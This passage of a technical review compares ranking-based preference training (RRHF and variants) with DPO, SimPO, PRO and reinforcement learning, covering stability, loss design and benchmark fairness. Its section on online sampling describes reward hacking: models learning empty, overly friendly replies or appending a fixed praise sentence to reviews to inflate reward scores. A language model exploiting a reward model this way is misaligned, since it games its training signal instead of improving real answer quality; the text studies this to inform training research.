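The RRHF-V experiments mainly tested how well training tolerates changes in its settings, and it tolerated them poorly. Lowering the margin constant from 0.4 to 0.35 reduced F1 on AMBER by 3.8 points, and training collapsed with ten false descriptions per image.

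### Repeated runs and settings in RRHF

The three runs of RRHF from Alpaca ended with average rewards of −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, a standard deviation of about 0.02. That spread is small compared with the gain of 0.15 over the starting model. But it is as large as the gain of 0.02 from a third round of sampling and training, so the third round's gain could be chance.

Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they sampled new candidate answers for each run. If all three runs used the same answers, the spread doesn't include variation from sampling. They also don't report repeated runs for PPO, so their results can't show that RRHF is more repeatable than PPO.

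RRHF trained well with the same settings as SFT, but this shows only that one set of settings works. When Yuan and colleagues varied the sampling method, the effect depended on the starting model. Replacing diverse beam search with plain beam search lowered perplexity from 67 to 17 for LLaMA, but only from 14.8 to 14.4 for Alpaca. They suggest that perplexity changed so much for LLaMA because the model had not learned to follow instructions.

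### Sampling new answers during training

In one RRHF experiment, Yuan and colleagues generated candidate answers with a copy of the model being trained, which they updated every 32 training steps. The copy wrote four new answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them during training. The candidates for each prompt also included the two answers from the dataset.

| Version | Average reward | Perplexity |
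|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 | 14.3 |
| RRHF with fixed answers | −1.03 | 14.8 |
| RRHF with online sampling | 0.34 | 63.8 |
| RRHF with online sampling and a KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.8 |

The model reached a reward of 0.34 by producing text that the reward model overrated. The preferred answers in the dataset averaged only −1.24, yet Yuan and colleagues found the model's answers "very friendly but meaningless". The model thanked the user, replied to its own thanks and offered more help.

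A KL penalty largely prevented this. Before ranking the answers, Yuan and colleagues reduced each reward according to how much more probable the answer had become:

$$\tilde r = r - 0.01 \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose an empty but friendly answer of 50 tokens has a reward of 0.3, and its typical token has become 20 times as probable as under the starting model. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole answer is then about 150, and a penalty of 0.01 times that logarithm lowers the reward to −1.2. A useful answer with a reward of −1.0 and a logarithm of 10 drops only to −1.1, so it now ranks above the empty one.

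With the penalty, the average reward was higher than the −1.03 reached by both PPO and RRHF with fixed answers. However, this result comes from a single run, and human judges did not evaluate this version. The penalty also requires a reference model and a well-chosen coefficient, and Yuan and colleagues concede that this goes against their original aim of avoiding both.

The film-review test produced a similar collapse. With online sampling and no penalty, GPT-2 earned a reward of 0.990, compared with 0.861 for fixed answers. It did so by adding "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone" to different reviews, in one case right after a complaint about an awful character. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 lowered the reward to 0.635, so it also removed most of the possible gain over the SFT model's 0.539.

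Perplexity did not reveal the collapse in this test. It was 32.08 for both the collapsed model and the model trained on fixed answers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the repeated sentence explains how the reward could be so high while perplexity stayed normal. But perplexity was between 32.077 and 32.088 for all four versions of RRHF in the test, although some wrote very different text, so it may hardly have reflected the generated reviews.

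### Over-optimising a reward model

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the real quality of the answers stops improving or gets worse. It happens because the reward model can mistakenly give an answer a high score, and training favours these answers as well as the good ones.

Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of four answers then scores about 1.46 above the mean on average, but only half of that, 0.73, comes from better quality. The other half is error in the answer's favour.

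Even a fixed list of answers leads to some over-optimisation. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation affects RRHF, PPO and best-of-n sampling. In their preliminary experiments, RRHF was prone to this when the model wrote new answers during training or between rounds.

Sampling during training makes the problem worse because each error can affect the next set of answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are empty but friendly, and the reward model always ranks such an answer first. A list of four then has about a 4% chance of containing one. If the model learns to imitate the best of four perfectly, 4% of its answers will be empty but friendly. Repeating this with new lists from the updated model raises the share to 15%, then 47%, then 92%. The share stays at 4% if the lists are fixed, because the updated model's answers never enter the data.

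Multimodal models can also over-optimise a score. Restore-R1's images scored well but were further from the clean originals than AgenticIR's. JarvisIR's gains were uneven when MUSIQ was the only reward.

### What fixed answers leave out

The protection also prevents a model from learning from comparisons that aren't in the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this limit for models that learn from recorded behaviour without further interaction. These models can't explore alternatives outside the recording, which makes it hard to do better than the examples.

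RRHF's limit is somewhat looser because developers can add candidate answers from people or stronger models. But if all the candidates came from JarvisIR's SFT model, a restoration plan that this model never wrote would never receive a reward, even if it were the best.

Lin and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed set of answers can still over-optimise for them, because training never measures the quality of its new answers. A model trained with RRHF could therefore fit its ranked lists well and still write worse answers to new prompts.

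### Mixing fixed and new answers

MRRHF's lists combine answers from the fixed SFT model with new answers from the model being trained. The table shows the results when Lin and colleagues changed this mix or removed the entropy term. The last two columns give image-quality scores on the test photographs.

| Version | Training reward | Distinct answers | MUSIQ | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 66.62 | 3.82 |
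| Original RRHF | 0.40 | 3.12 | 63.89 | 3.59 |
| MRRHF, fixed answers only | 0.43 | 3.63 | 64.12 | 3.62 |
| MRRHF, new answers only | −0.87 | 1.27 | – | – |
| MRRHF, both, without the entropy term | 0.50 | 4.56 | 65.06 | 3.87 |
| MRRHF, both, with the entropy term | 0.67 | 6.55 | 71.43 | 4.41 |

Training on only new answers at first produced higher rewards and more varied answers, but the model then collapsed into repetitive and invalid ones. Lin and colleagues suspect that the range of possible answers was too large without further constraints, and that the model couldn't recover because its own candidates had become so poor.

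Recovery is difficult partly because of how the loss works. The lists averaged 1.27 distinct answers, so most contained the same answer several times, which left almost nothing to rank. The cross-entropy term still trains the model to copy the top answer, however low its reward, because RRHF and MRRHF compare answers only with one another.

This differs from the online collapse in the text experiments, where the reward went up because the model had learned to exploit the reward model. JarvisIR's reward went down because its answers became worse even as measured by the scorers.

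Fixed answers can prevent a collapse like JarvisIR's. If every list includes some reasonable plans from the SFT model, those plans outrank the invalid ones, and training moves the model back towards them. But fixed answers don't necessarily prevent reward exploitation. In RRHF's online experiment, every list included two fixed answers from the dataset, and the model still collapsed because the reward model gave the empty friendly text higher scores. MRRHF's mixed sampling therefore offers little protection if the image-quality models score some kind of damaged or altered photograph too highly.

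The number of distinct answers is also hard to compare between versions, because a list that combines two sources may be longer than a list from one. If mixing doubled the number of candidates, a rise from 3.63 to 6.55 distinct answers could come mostly from the extra candidates. The share of answers that are distinct would be a better measure, but Lin and colleagues give only the count.

### How reliable is the ablation?

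In the text of their supplement, Lin and colleagues give MRRHF's reward gain over the original RRHF as 0.19, but the gain in their table is 0.27. The 0.19 may be a slip or a leftover from an earlier version of the experiment. The other differences in the text match the table.

A bigger problem is that each row shows a single result, without repeated runs or any measure of spread. The main paper mentions running the competing restoration networks several times, but to get their best performance, not to measure how much training varies.

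These results make repeated runs especially desirable. MRRHF adds mixed sampling, an entropy term and reward-gap weights to RRHF. Removing any one of them left MUSIQ between 63.2 and 65.1, below the SFT model's 66.6. Removing all three gave 63.9, which is no worse than removing the reward-gap weights alone. Either the additions work only in combination, or the results depend strongly on settings and chance, in which case MRRHF would be less stable than the label on its best result suggests.

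Very small batches could increase the variation between runs. MRRHF's batch size is listed as 1 in the main paper and 2 in the supplement, while Yuan and colleagues used 64 prompts per update. If MRRHF's figures are per GPU, the total would be 8 or 16, still much smaller than 64.

Other researchers can now test this. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) announced the release of the MRRHF training code on 19 August 2025 and of the paper's test photographs on 1 October, both on the project's code page. Repeating the work exactly may still be difficult, because the page lists a different set of restoration tools from the paper's. The list omits StableSR-turbo, which removed the blur in JarvisIR's improved plan for the rainy photograph.

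### The sign of the entropy term

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the available options. Lin and colleagues define the entropy term as

$$L_{\mathrm{er}} = -\sum_a \rho(a \mid y) \log \rho(a \mid y)$$

Here $\rho$ is the model being trained, $y$ is its current state, and $a$ is a possible next action, presumably the next token. This is the standard formula for entropy, and the printed loss adds it with a weight of 0.1.

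Suppose the next token decides between two tools for removing haze. If the model gives each a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. Adding the term to the loss contributes 0.069 in the even case and 0.033 in the uneven one, so training would favour the uneven split. To encourage variety, as Lin and colleagues intend, the loss has to subtract the entropy:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{rank}} + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{ft}} - 0.1\,L_{\mathrm{er}}$$

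The ablation suggests that the experiments used this version, because removing the term reduced the number of distinct answers from 6.55 to 4.56. If the code had penalised entropy, removing the term should have increased that number. A single run can't prove this, and the overview on Lin and colleagues' code page doesn't give the loss formula. Settling the question would require checking the line in the training code that calculates the loss.

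Even with the right sign, the entropy term has little effect where one option is consistently best. If the same tool always appeared in the top answer, the cross-entropy and entropy terms together would favour giving it a probability of just over 99%, instead of 100%. The entropy term matters more when the top answers for similar photographs use different tools, because the cross-entropy then favours a different tool in different examples. It also needs new samples to be useful, because more varied probabilities can't add an answer to a list that the SFT model wrote before training.

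### When good answers become less probable

Another kind of instability can occur even with fixed answers and no reward model. DPO often makes both the preferred and rejected answers less probable, which researchers call likelihood or probability displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 studies that report it.

In the *DPO-Shift* (2025) experiments, the average log-probability over the test set fell for both preferred and rejected answers, although some individual answers became more probable.

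The loss can improve while this happens, as it can with the earlier answers A and C. A is the better answer and starts with a total log-probability of −18, while C starts at −14. If training moves A to −20 and C to −24, A becomes only about a seventh as probable as before. But C's log-probability has fallen further than A's, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37.

This can happen even though the loss directly raises A's probability. The two answers use the same model weights and may share most of their words, so a step that makes C less probable can also make A less probable. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, any probability that A and C lose goes to answers outside the dataset. That is harmless if those answers are good paraphrases of A, but nobody has ranked them, so they could be worse than C.

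The problem may be particularly serious for vision-language models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACPO* that as the preferred answers lose probability, the model stops relying on the picture and falls back on what usually appears in similar texts. They call this "Visual Anchor Collapse" and blame it for many hallucinations. To prevent it, they scale the preferred and rejected terms of the DPO loss differently, so that the preferred answer loses less probability when the rejected one is pushed down. In tests on InternVL models, this reversed the decline in the preferred answers' rewards, which DPO measures by how much their probability has grown relative to the reference model. The result is stronger evidence that falling probabilities were a problem than that they cause hallucinations in the way the paper describes.

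RRHF's rank loss permits the same decline. If A and C each have 20 tokens, the change in the example lowers the rank loss from 0.2 to zero. Whether the full loss prevents the decline depends on how developers implement the cross-entropy on A. If they sum it over tokens, as in the printed formula, the total loss rises from 18.2 to 20, which discourages the change. If they average it, the total falls from 1.1 to 1.0, so training can correct the order even though A becomes less probable.

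The cross-entropy term also directly raises the probability of only the top answer. In a list of six, the second-best answer may be nearly as good, but the loss doesn't directly penalize a drop in its probability unless it falls below a worse answer.

Experiments with related methods suggest that this support matters. AMP's developers saw repeated words and phrases until they added a term that raises the probability of the best answer, and RRHF-V did worse without its cross-entropy term. But Yuan and colleagues never tested RRHF without the cross-entropy term, and they don't report how the log-probability of the best answers changed during training. Their perplexity figures don't show this either, because they come from a separate GPT-2 model. Developers who use RRHF could check for the problem with almost no extra computation, because training already calculates $p$ for every answer at every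 step.

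## How do ranking losses fare against DPO and reinforcement learning in direct tests?

RRHF, MRRHF and RRHF-V each beat the alternatives tested in the papers that introduced them. Comparisons by other groups are a better guide, especially when they train the same model on the same data with each method. Most of these comparisons use text.

### RRHF among SimPO's baselines

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods, including RRHF and DPO. The comparison between DPO and RRHF is the most trustworthy part, because they had a stake in SimPO's success but not in whether DPO beat RRHF.

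They trained two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, text models from 2023 and 2024. For the base versions, they ran SFT themselves and then trained on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For the instruct versions, they started from ready-made chat models, generated five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with them, and used a scorer called PairRM to pick the best and worst.

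The table shows win rates, in per cent, on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo judges the trained model's answer against its own, and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. In the last row, the training pairs were selected using ArmoRM, a stronger scorer.

| Starting model | Before | RRHF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 8.4 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral, instruct | 17.1 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
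| Llama 3, base | 6.2 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 26.0 | 31.3 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3, instruct, stronger scorer | 26.0 | 37.9 | 48.2 | 53.7 |

RRHF improved every model, but by only 37% to 85% as much as DPO. The uncorrected win rates have standard deviations of roughly 1 to 1.4 points, so DPO's 1.5-point lead on Mistral instruct could be chance, but its other leads are probably real. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, RRHF scored 18.1% on Mistral instruct and DPO scored 16.3%, a difference that is again within the margin of error. RRHF lost to DPO on the other models.

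The paper gives two different sets of RRHF results for Llama 3 base. The scores listed for RRHF in the main results are listed for another method, SLiC-HF, in the appendix, where RRHF has a win rate of 10.8%. RRHF is well behind DPO in either set.

Meng and colleagues tuned all the methods themselves, trying four learning rates for each. They also tried four weights for RRHF's cross-entropy term, three values of $\beta$ for DPO, and two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. If they tried every combination, RRHF had 16 settings, DPO 12 and SimPO 48. RRHF was therefore tuned at least as thoroughly as DPO, but part of SimPO's lead could come from its larger search.

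Every method trained on only two answers per prompt, so the test still left out RRHF's main feature, the ability to rank more than two. The cross-entropy term may also have outweighed the rank loss, even at its lowest weight of 0.1. At that weight, for a preferred answer of 300 tokens, the term would push up each token's probability 30 times as hard as the rank loss does if the code sums the term over tokens, as in the printed formula, but only a tenth as hard if the code averages it.

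### What the cross-entropy term costs

Another experiment by Meng and colleagues suggests that this term explains much of RRHF's deficit. When they added it to SimPO on Llama 3 instruct, with the stronger scorer, the win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, not far above RRHF's 37.9%. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

RRHF shows a similar trade-off on the two Llama models:

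| GSM8K accuracy | Before | RRHF | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 28.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral, instruct | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3, base | 46.3 | 44.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 68.7 | 66.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

None of the training data was chosen to teach maths, so the table shows how much of their existing maths skill the models kept after training. Llama 3 instruct lost 19 points with DPO and less than 3 with RRHF. But RRHF removed most of Mistral base's ability to solve these problems. Training a model to copy good answers can therefore preserve its other skills, but not reliably.

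SimPO's ablations are also relevant to RRHF because they test one feature the two methods share, division by length, and one RRHF lacks, the margin. Without division by length, SimPO's win rate on Mistral base fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Without the margin, the win rate fell to 16.8% on Mistral base but by only 1.2 points on Mistral instruct.

### PRO's 3.1-point lead

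Song and colleagues compared PRO with RRHF, DPO and RLHF on LLaMA-7B, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They started with the dataset's two answers for each prompt, then added a third written by either Alpaca or ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the longer lists, and another scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 100.

| Training answers | SFT on the best | RLHF | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
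|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the dataset | 48.8 | 48.9 | 52.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| Those two and Alpaca's | 57.7 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| Those two and ChatGPT's | 63.8 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 68.0 |

With two answers per prompt, PRO beat RRHF by 3.1 points overall, but most of that lead came from harmlessness prompts, where it led by 9.0 points. On the three sets of helpfulness prompts, it led by 0.3, 0.8 and 2.6 points.

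RRHF also did worse than plain SFT on the best answer in both tests with three answers. In Yuan and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, the rank loss raised the reward by 0.11. Song and colleagues attribute RRHF's poor results to its pairwise comparisons, which they argue miss global differences in a long ranking. That explanation is doubtful, because DPO also compares pairs and beat PRO when the third answer came from Alpaca.

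PRO's ablation offers little evidence that the full order matters. When Song and colleagues compared the top answer with the others but ignored the order of the rest, the score fell by 0.6 points with Alpaca's answer and 0.2 with ChatGPT's.

Tuning could account for some of the differences between methods. The PRO paper's main text lists settings for PRO but doesn't describe how the baselines were tuned. Its evidence that PRO outperforms RRHF is therefore weaker than Meng and colleagues' evidence that DPO does.

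Adding a third answer, written by ChatGPT, raised scores more than switching between DPO, RRHF and PRO did. RRHF gained 10.9 points, DPO 11.3 and PRO 12.6, while the methods never differed by more than 4.9 points on the same data.

### A newer test on arithmetic

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested DPO and a variant of RRHF on a more recent text model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained only on questions for which all eight of the model's sampled answers were correct. A scorer ranked the eight answers by quality, and they tested whether training on this ranking helped the model answer harder questions.

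Their variant multiplies each pair's rank loss by $\sigma(r_j - r_i)$, the sigmoid of the gap between the two answers' scores. When another model judges the answers, each score is the share of comparisons the answer won, so the gap can't exceed 1. The weight then lies between 0.5 and 0.73, which makes the variant close to ordinary RRHF.

One task was to add and subtract six to ten numbers, each six to ten digits long, and the other was GSM8K. Before training, the model solved 10.6% of the arithmetic problems and 67.8% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt. SFT on correct answers raised these figures to 19.4% and 68.1%.

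| How the answers were ranked | Sums, DPO | Sums, RRHF variant | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, RRHF variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy first | 16.3 | 29.3 | 71.2 | 70.5 |
| By the model itself | 14.0 | 21.2 | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| By the larger Qwen3-30B | – | – | 75.5 | 70.3 |
| At random | – | – | 67.7 | 64.6 |

The RRHF variant clearly did best on sums, but this doesn't show that its rank loss is better than DPO. DPO did worse than SFT, so the benefit seems to come from copying correct answers, which DPO has no term for. Ranking by entropy also leaves the rank loss little to correct. The entropy at each step is the average negative log-probability of the token the model will write, so a low-entropy answer usually has a high $p$ already, and most pairs would start in the right order. The gain over SFT could then come largely from copying the lowest-entropy answer, since ordinary SFT did not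 use the scores.

On GSM8K, DPO won with every scorer. When the ranking was random, and so contained no information, DPO left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, while the RRHF variant lowered it by 3.3 points. The rank loss probably caused this drop, since copying a randomly chosen correct answer should have much the same effect as SFT.

For RRHF, the model's own judgements were worse than random. They correlated negatively with the larger model's ranking (−0.2). Hiss and colleagues suggest that bad rankings harm DPO less because its reference model limits how far training can move the model. RRHF has only its cross-entropy term to limit that movement.

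### Four methods on 5,000 visual questions

Comparisons on multimodal models rarely include RRHF, but some test its components. In *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, Li, Lin and Pei (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on 5,084 questions about images. About half concerned scientific graphs, and the rest came from a dataset designed to reduce hallucinations. LLaVA wrote four answers to each question, and Google's Gemini Pro rated them for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

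Li and colleagues then compared four methods:

- SFT on answers that Gemini wrote itself.
- SteerLM, which is SFT with a description of the desired quality added to the prompt.
- Rejection sampling, which is SFT on the best of LLaVA's four answers.
- DPO on the best answer and one that scored at least two points lower.

Rejection sampling is essentially RRHF without the rank loss. The first four benchmarks in the table use questions about images, which are open-ended in the first two and multiple-choice or yes-or-no in the next two. MT-Bench tests text conversation.

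| Method | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | MMBench | POPE F1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.1 | 36.3 | 67.4 | 85.9 | 5.99 |
| SFT on Gemini's answers | 63.7 | 36.5 | 65.4 | 85.0 | 5.01 |
| SteerLM | 67.0 | 35.2 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 5.70 |
| Rejection sampling | 70.6 | 38.0 | 67.6 | 88.3 | 6.22 |
| DPO | 79.1 | 41.2 | 66.8 | 87.0 | 6.73 |

DPO worked best on open-ended questions, while rejection sampling did best on questions with fixed answers. Training the model on its own best answers also improved it more than training it on Gemini's.

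The size of DPO's lead is uncertain because Li and colleagues tuned only DPO. They tried three values of $\beta$, two learning rates, and either total or average log-probabilities, and chose the settings that did best on LLaVA-Bench, which is also one of the reported tests. The other methods used the settings from LLaVA's original instruction training, including a learning rate eight times as high as DPO's. The data also differed slightly, because DPO's excluded questions on which no answer was clearly worse than the best.

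Another doubt comes from a test in which Li and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs and retrained with DPO. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.73 with no pairs swapped to 6.35 with a quarter swapped and 6.26 with half swapped, which they take as proof that the ratings contain a real signal. But when half the pairs are wrong, the preferences cancel out on average, and the model still gained 0.27 points, compared with 0.74 on the unswapped data. It also scored slightly above rejection sampling. Either DPO training improves the score partly for reasons unrelated to the preferences, or a single run of this 160-sample test is too noisy to measure such differences.

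### Best-of-8, PPO-style training and DPO

In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained visual reward models, used them for best-of-8 sampling and reinforcement learning, and also ran DPO. They mainly wanted to show that text comparisons can improve a visual reward model, but their results from before they added text can be used to compare the three methods.

The ordinary reward model, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, was trained on about 83,000 pairs of answers about images. For reinforcement learning, the policy answered 50,000 prompts and the reward model scored its answers. DPO trained the policy directly on preference pairs, presumably the same ones.

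The first two columns of results come from AMBER's description task. The MM-Instruct score shows how often the model's answers beat those of the original LLaVA-1.5-13B.

| Model and method | Hallucination rate | Object coverage | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 37.1 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
| 7B, best-of-8 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 73.6 | 57.7 |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 49.1 | 72.8 | 51.1 |
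| 7B, DPO | 22.2 | 49.6 | 80.9 | 56.1 |
| 13B, before training | 37.2 | 50.6 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| 13B, best-of-8 | 26.6 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 73.1 |
| 13B, reinforcement learning | 23.2 | 41.1 | 78.2 | 52.6 |
| 13B, DPO | 15.7 | 49.2 | 84.2 | 65.6 |

DPO beat reinforcement learning on every measure for both models. Reinforcement learning lowered the 13B model's hallucination rate, but the model also mentioned far fewer of the objects in the image, which makes the improvement less impressive. DPO lowered the rate further with little loss of coverage.

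Reinforcement learning depended heavily on the reward model. When Wang and colleagues added selected text comparisons to the reward model's training, the 13B policy's MM-Instruct score after reinforcement learning rose from 52.6% to 65.8%. DPO also improved with the extra data, to 78.7%, and stayed ahead of reinforcement learning on all four measures for both models. These results apply to reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, which can make errors, and may not hold where a rule can check the answer.

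The best-of-8 results allow a rough estimate of how RRHF would perform here. In the original text experiments, RRHF came close to the best of its candidates. If one round with eight candidates did the same, RRHF would have a hallucination rate of about 29% on the smaller model, compared with 22% for DPO, and would do slightly better than DPO on MM-Instruct. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and DPO had the advantage of training directly on preference data.

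### The missing test against GRPO

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of RRHF itself with GRPO on a multimodal model, but there are results comparing GRPO with other methods. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 65.9 after GRPO, 3.1 points more than after SFT. The lead was 4.3 points on questions about charts and text in images.

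GRPO also improved the image encoder. Researchers took the encoder out of each trained model and tested how well its output could be used to identify objects in ImageNet, a standard photo collection. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher after GRPO than after SFT. The paper found similar benefits from DPO. RRHF might share them, since its rank loss also contrasts good answers with bad ones.

### What a fair comparison needs

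The easiest mistake in comparing RRHF with DPO is to give them different numbers of answers. RRHF makes 28 pairs from eight ranked answers, while DPO makes one pair if it uses only the best and worst. If RRHF wins, its loss may be better or it may have been trained on more data. Researchers can separate these explanations by running both methods twice, once on the same two answers and once on all 28 pairs. Hiss and colleagues gave their RRHF variant all eight answers and DPO only two. Meng and colleagues gave each method two, which is fair but doesn't test whether longer lists help.

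A training step on eight answers processes about four times as much text as a step on two, so DPO could cover four times as many prompts with roughly the same computation. However, DPO also needs computation for its reference model. Dropping that model made SimPO about 20% faster than a standard implementation of DPO, and RRHF on pairs should save a similar amount of time.

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues gave LPOI and DPO equal training time, but DPO probably overfitted. The comparison would be fairer if DPO's extra time were spent on new prompts. A comparison with GRPO should also count the time spent generating and scoring answers.

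The judge that grades the results should not have the same errors as the scorer that ranks the training answers. If one reward model does both, the method that best exploits its errors can win. Even a separate automatic judge can mislead if it favors longer answers. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, CPO beat SimPO on Mistral instruct by 22.6% to 21.0% with answers 50% longer.

Song and colleagues also compared PRO's answers with the dataset's preferred answers. GPT-4 chose PRO's in 55% of cases and the dataset's in 41%. Human judges chose PRO's in 22.5% and the dataset's in 21.3%, and called the rest ties. For answers about images, Li and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.1 between Gemini's ratings and human preferences in the LLaVA-RLHF data. They attribute this to the subjectivity of the human choices, but it leaves unclear whether training on Gemini's ratings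 produces answers people prefer.

Finally, researchers should try a similar number of settings for each method and choose among them using questions that are not in the final test. Meng and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. RRHF-V's developers tuned the ranking method but not DPO, the reverse of the problem in Li and colleagues' study.

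### Which findings survive

DPO's lead over RRHF on pairs of text answers is the best-supported result. Meng and colleagues trained both methods on the same pairs, tuned the settings for both, and used a different judge from the one that scored the training answers. The lead was clear on three of the four starting models. However, the result applies to general conversation, and RRHF's cross-entropy term may have been too strong.

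The benefit of better training answers also holds, because it appears within each method. When ArmoRM replaced PairRM for ranking answers on Llama 3 instruct, win rates rose by 6.6 points for RRHF, 7.9 for DPO and 9.0 for SimPO. DPO's lead over RRHF grew from 9.0 to 10.3 points, although Meng and colleagues write that better data makes the differences between methods less pronounced.

In *RoVRM*, DPO outperformed reinforcement learning on multimodal models of two sizes, but the two methods used the preference data differently. DPO also outperformed rejection sampling, though this result is less certain because the methods were tuned unequally. Neither result shows how well RRHF would work with a full list of answers about images.
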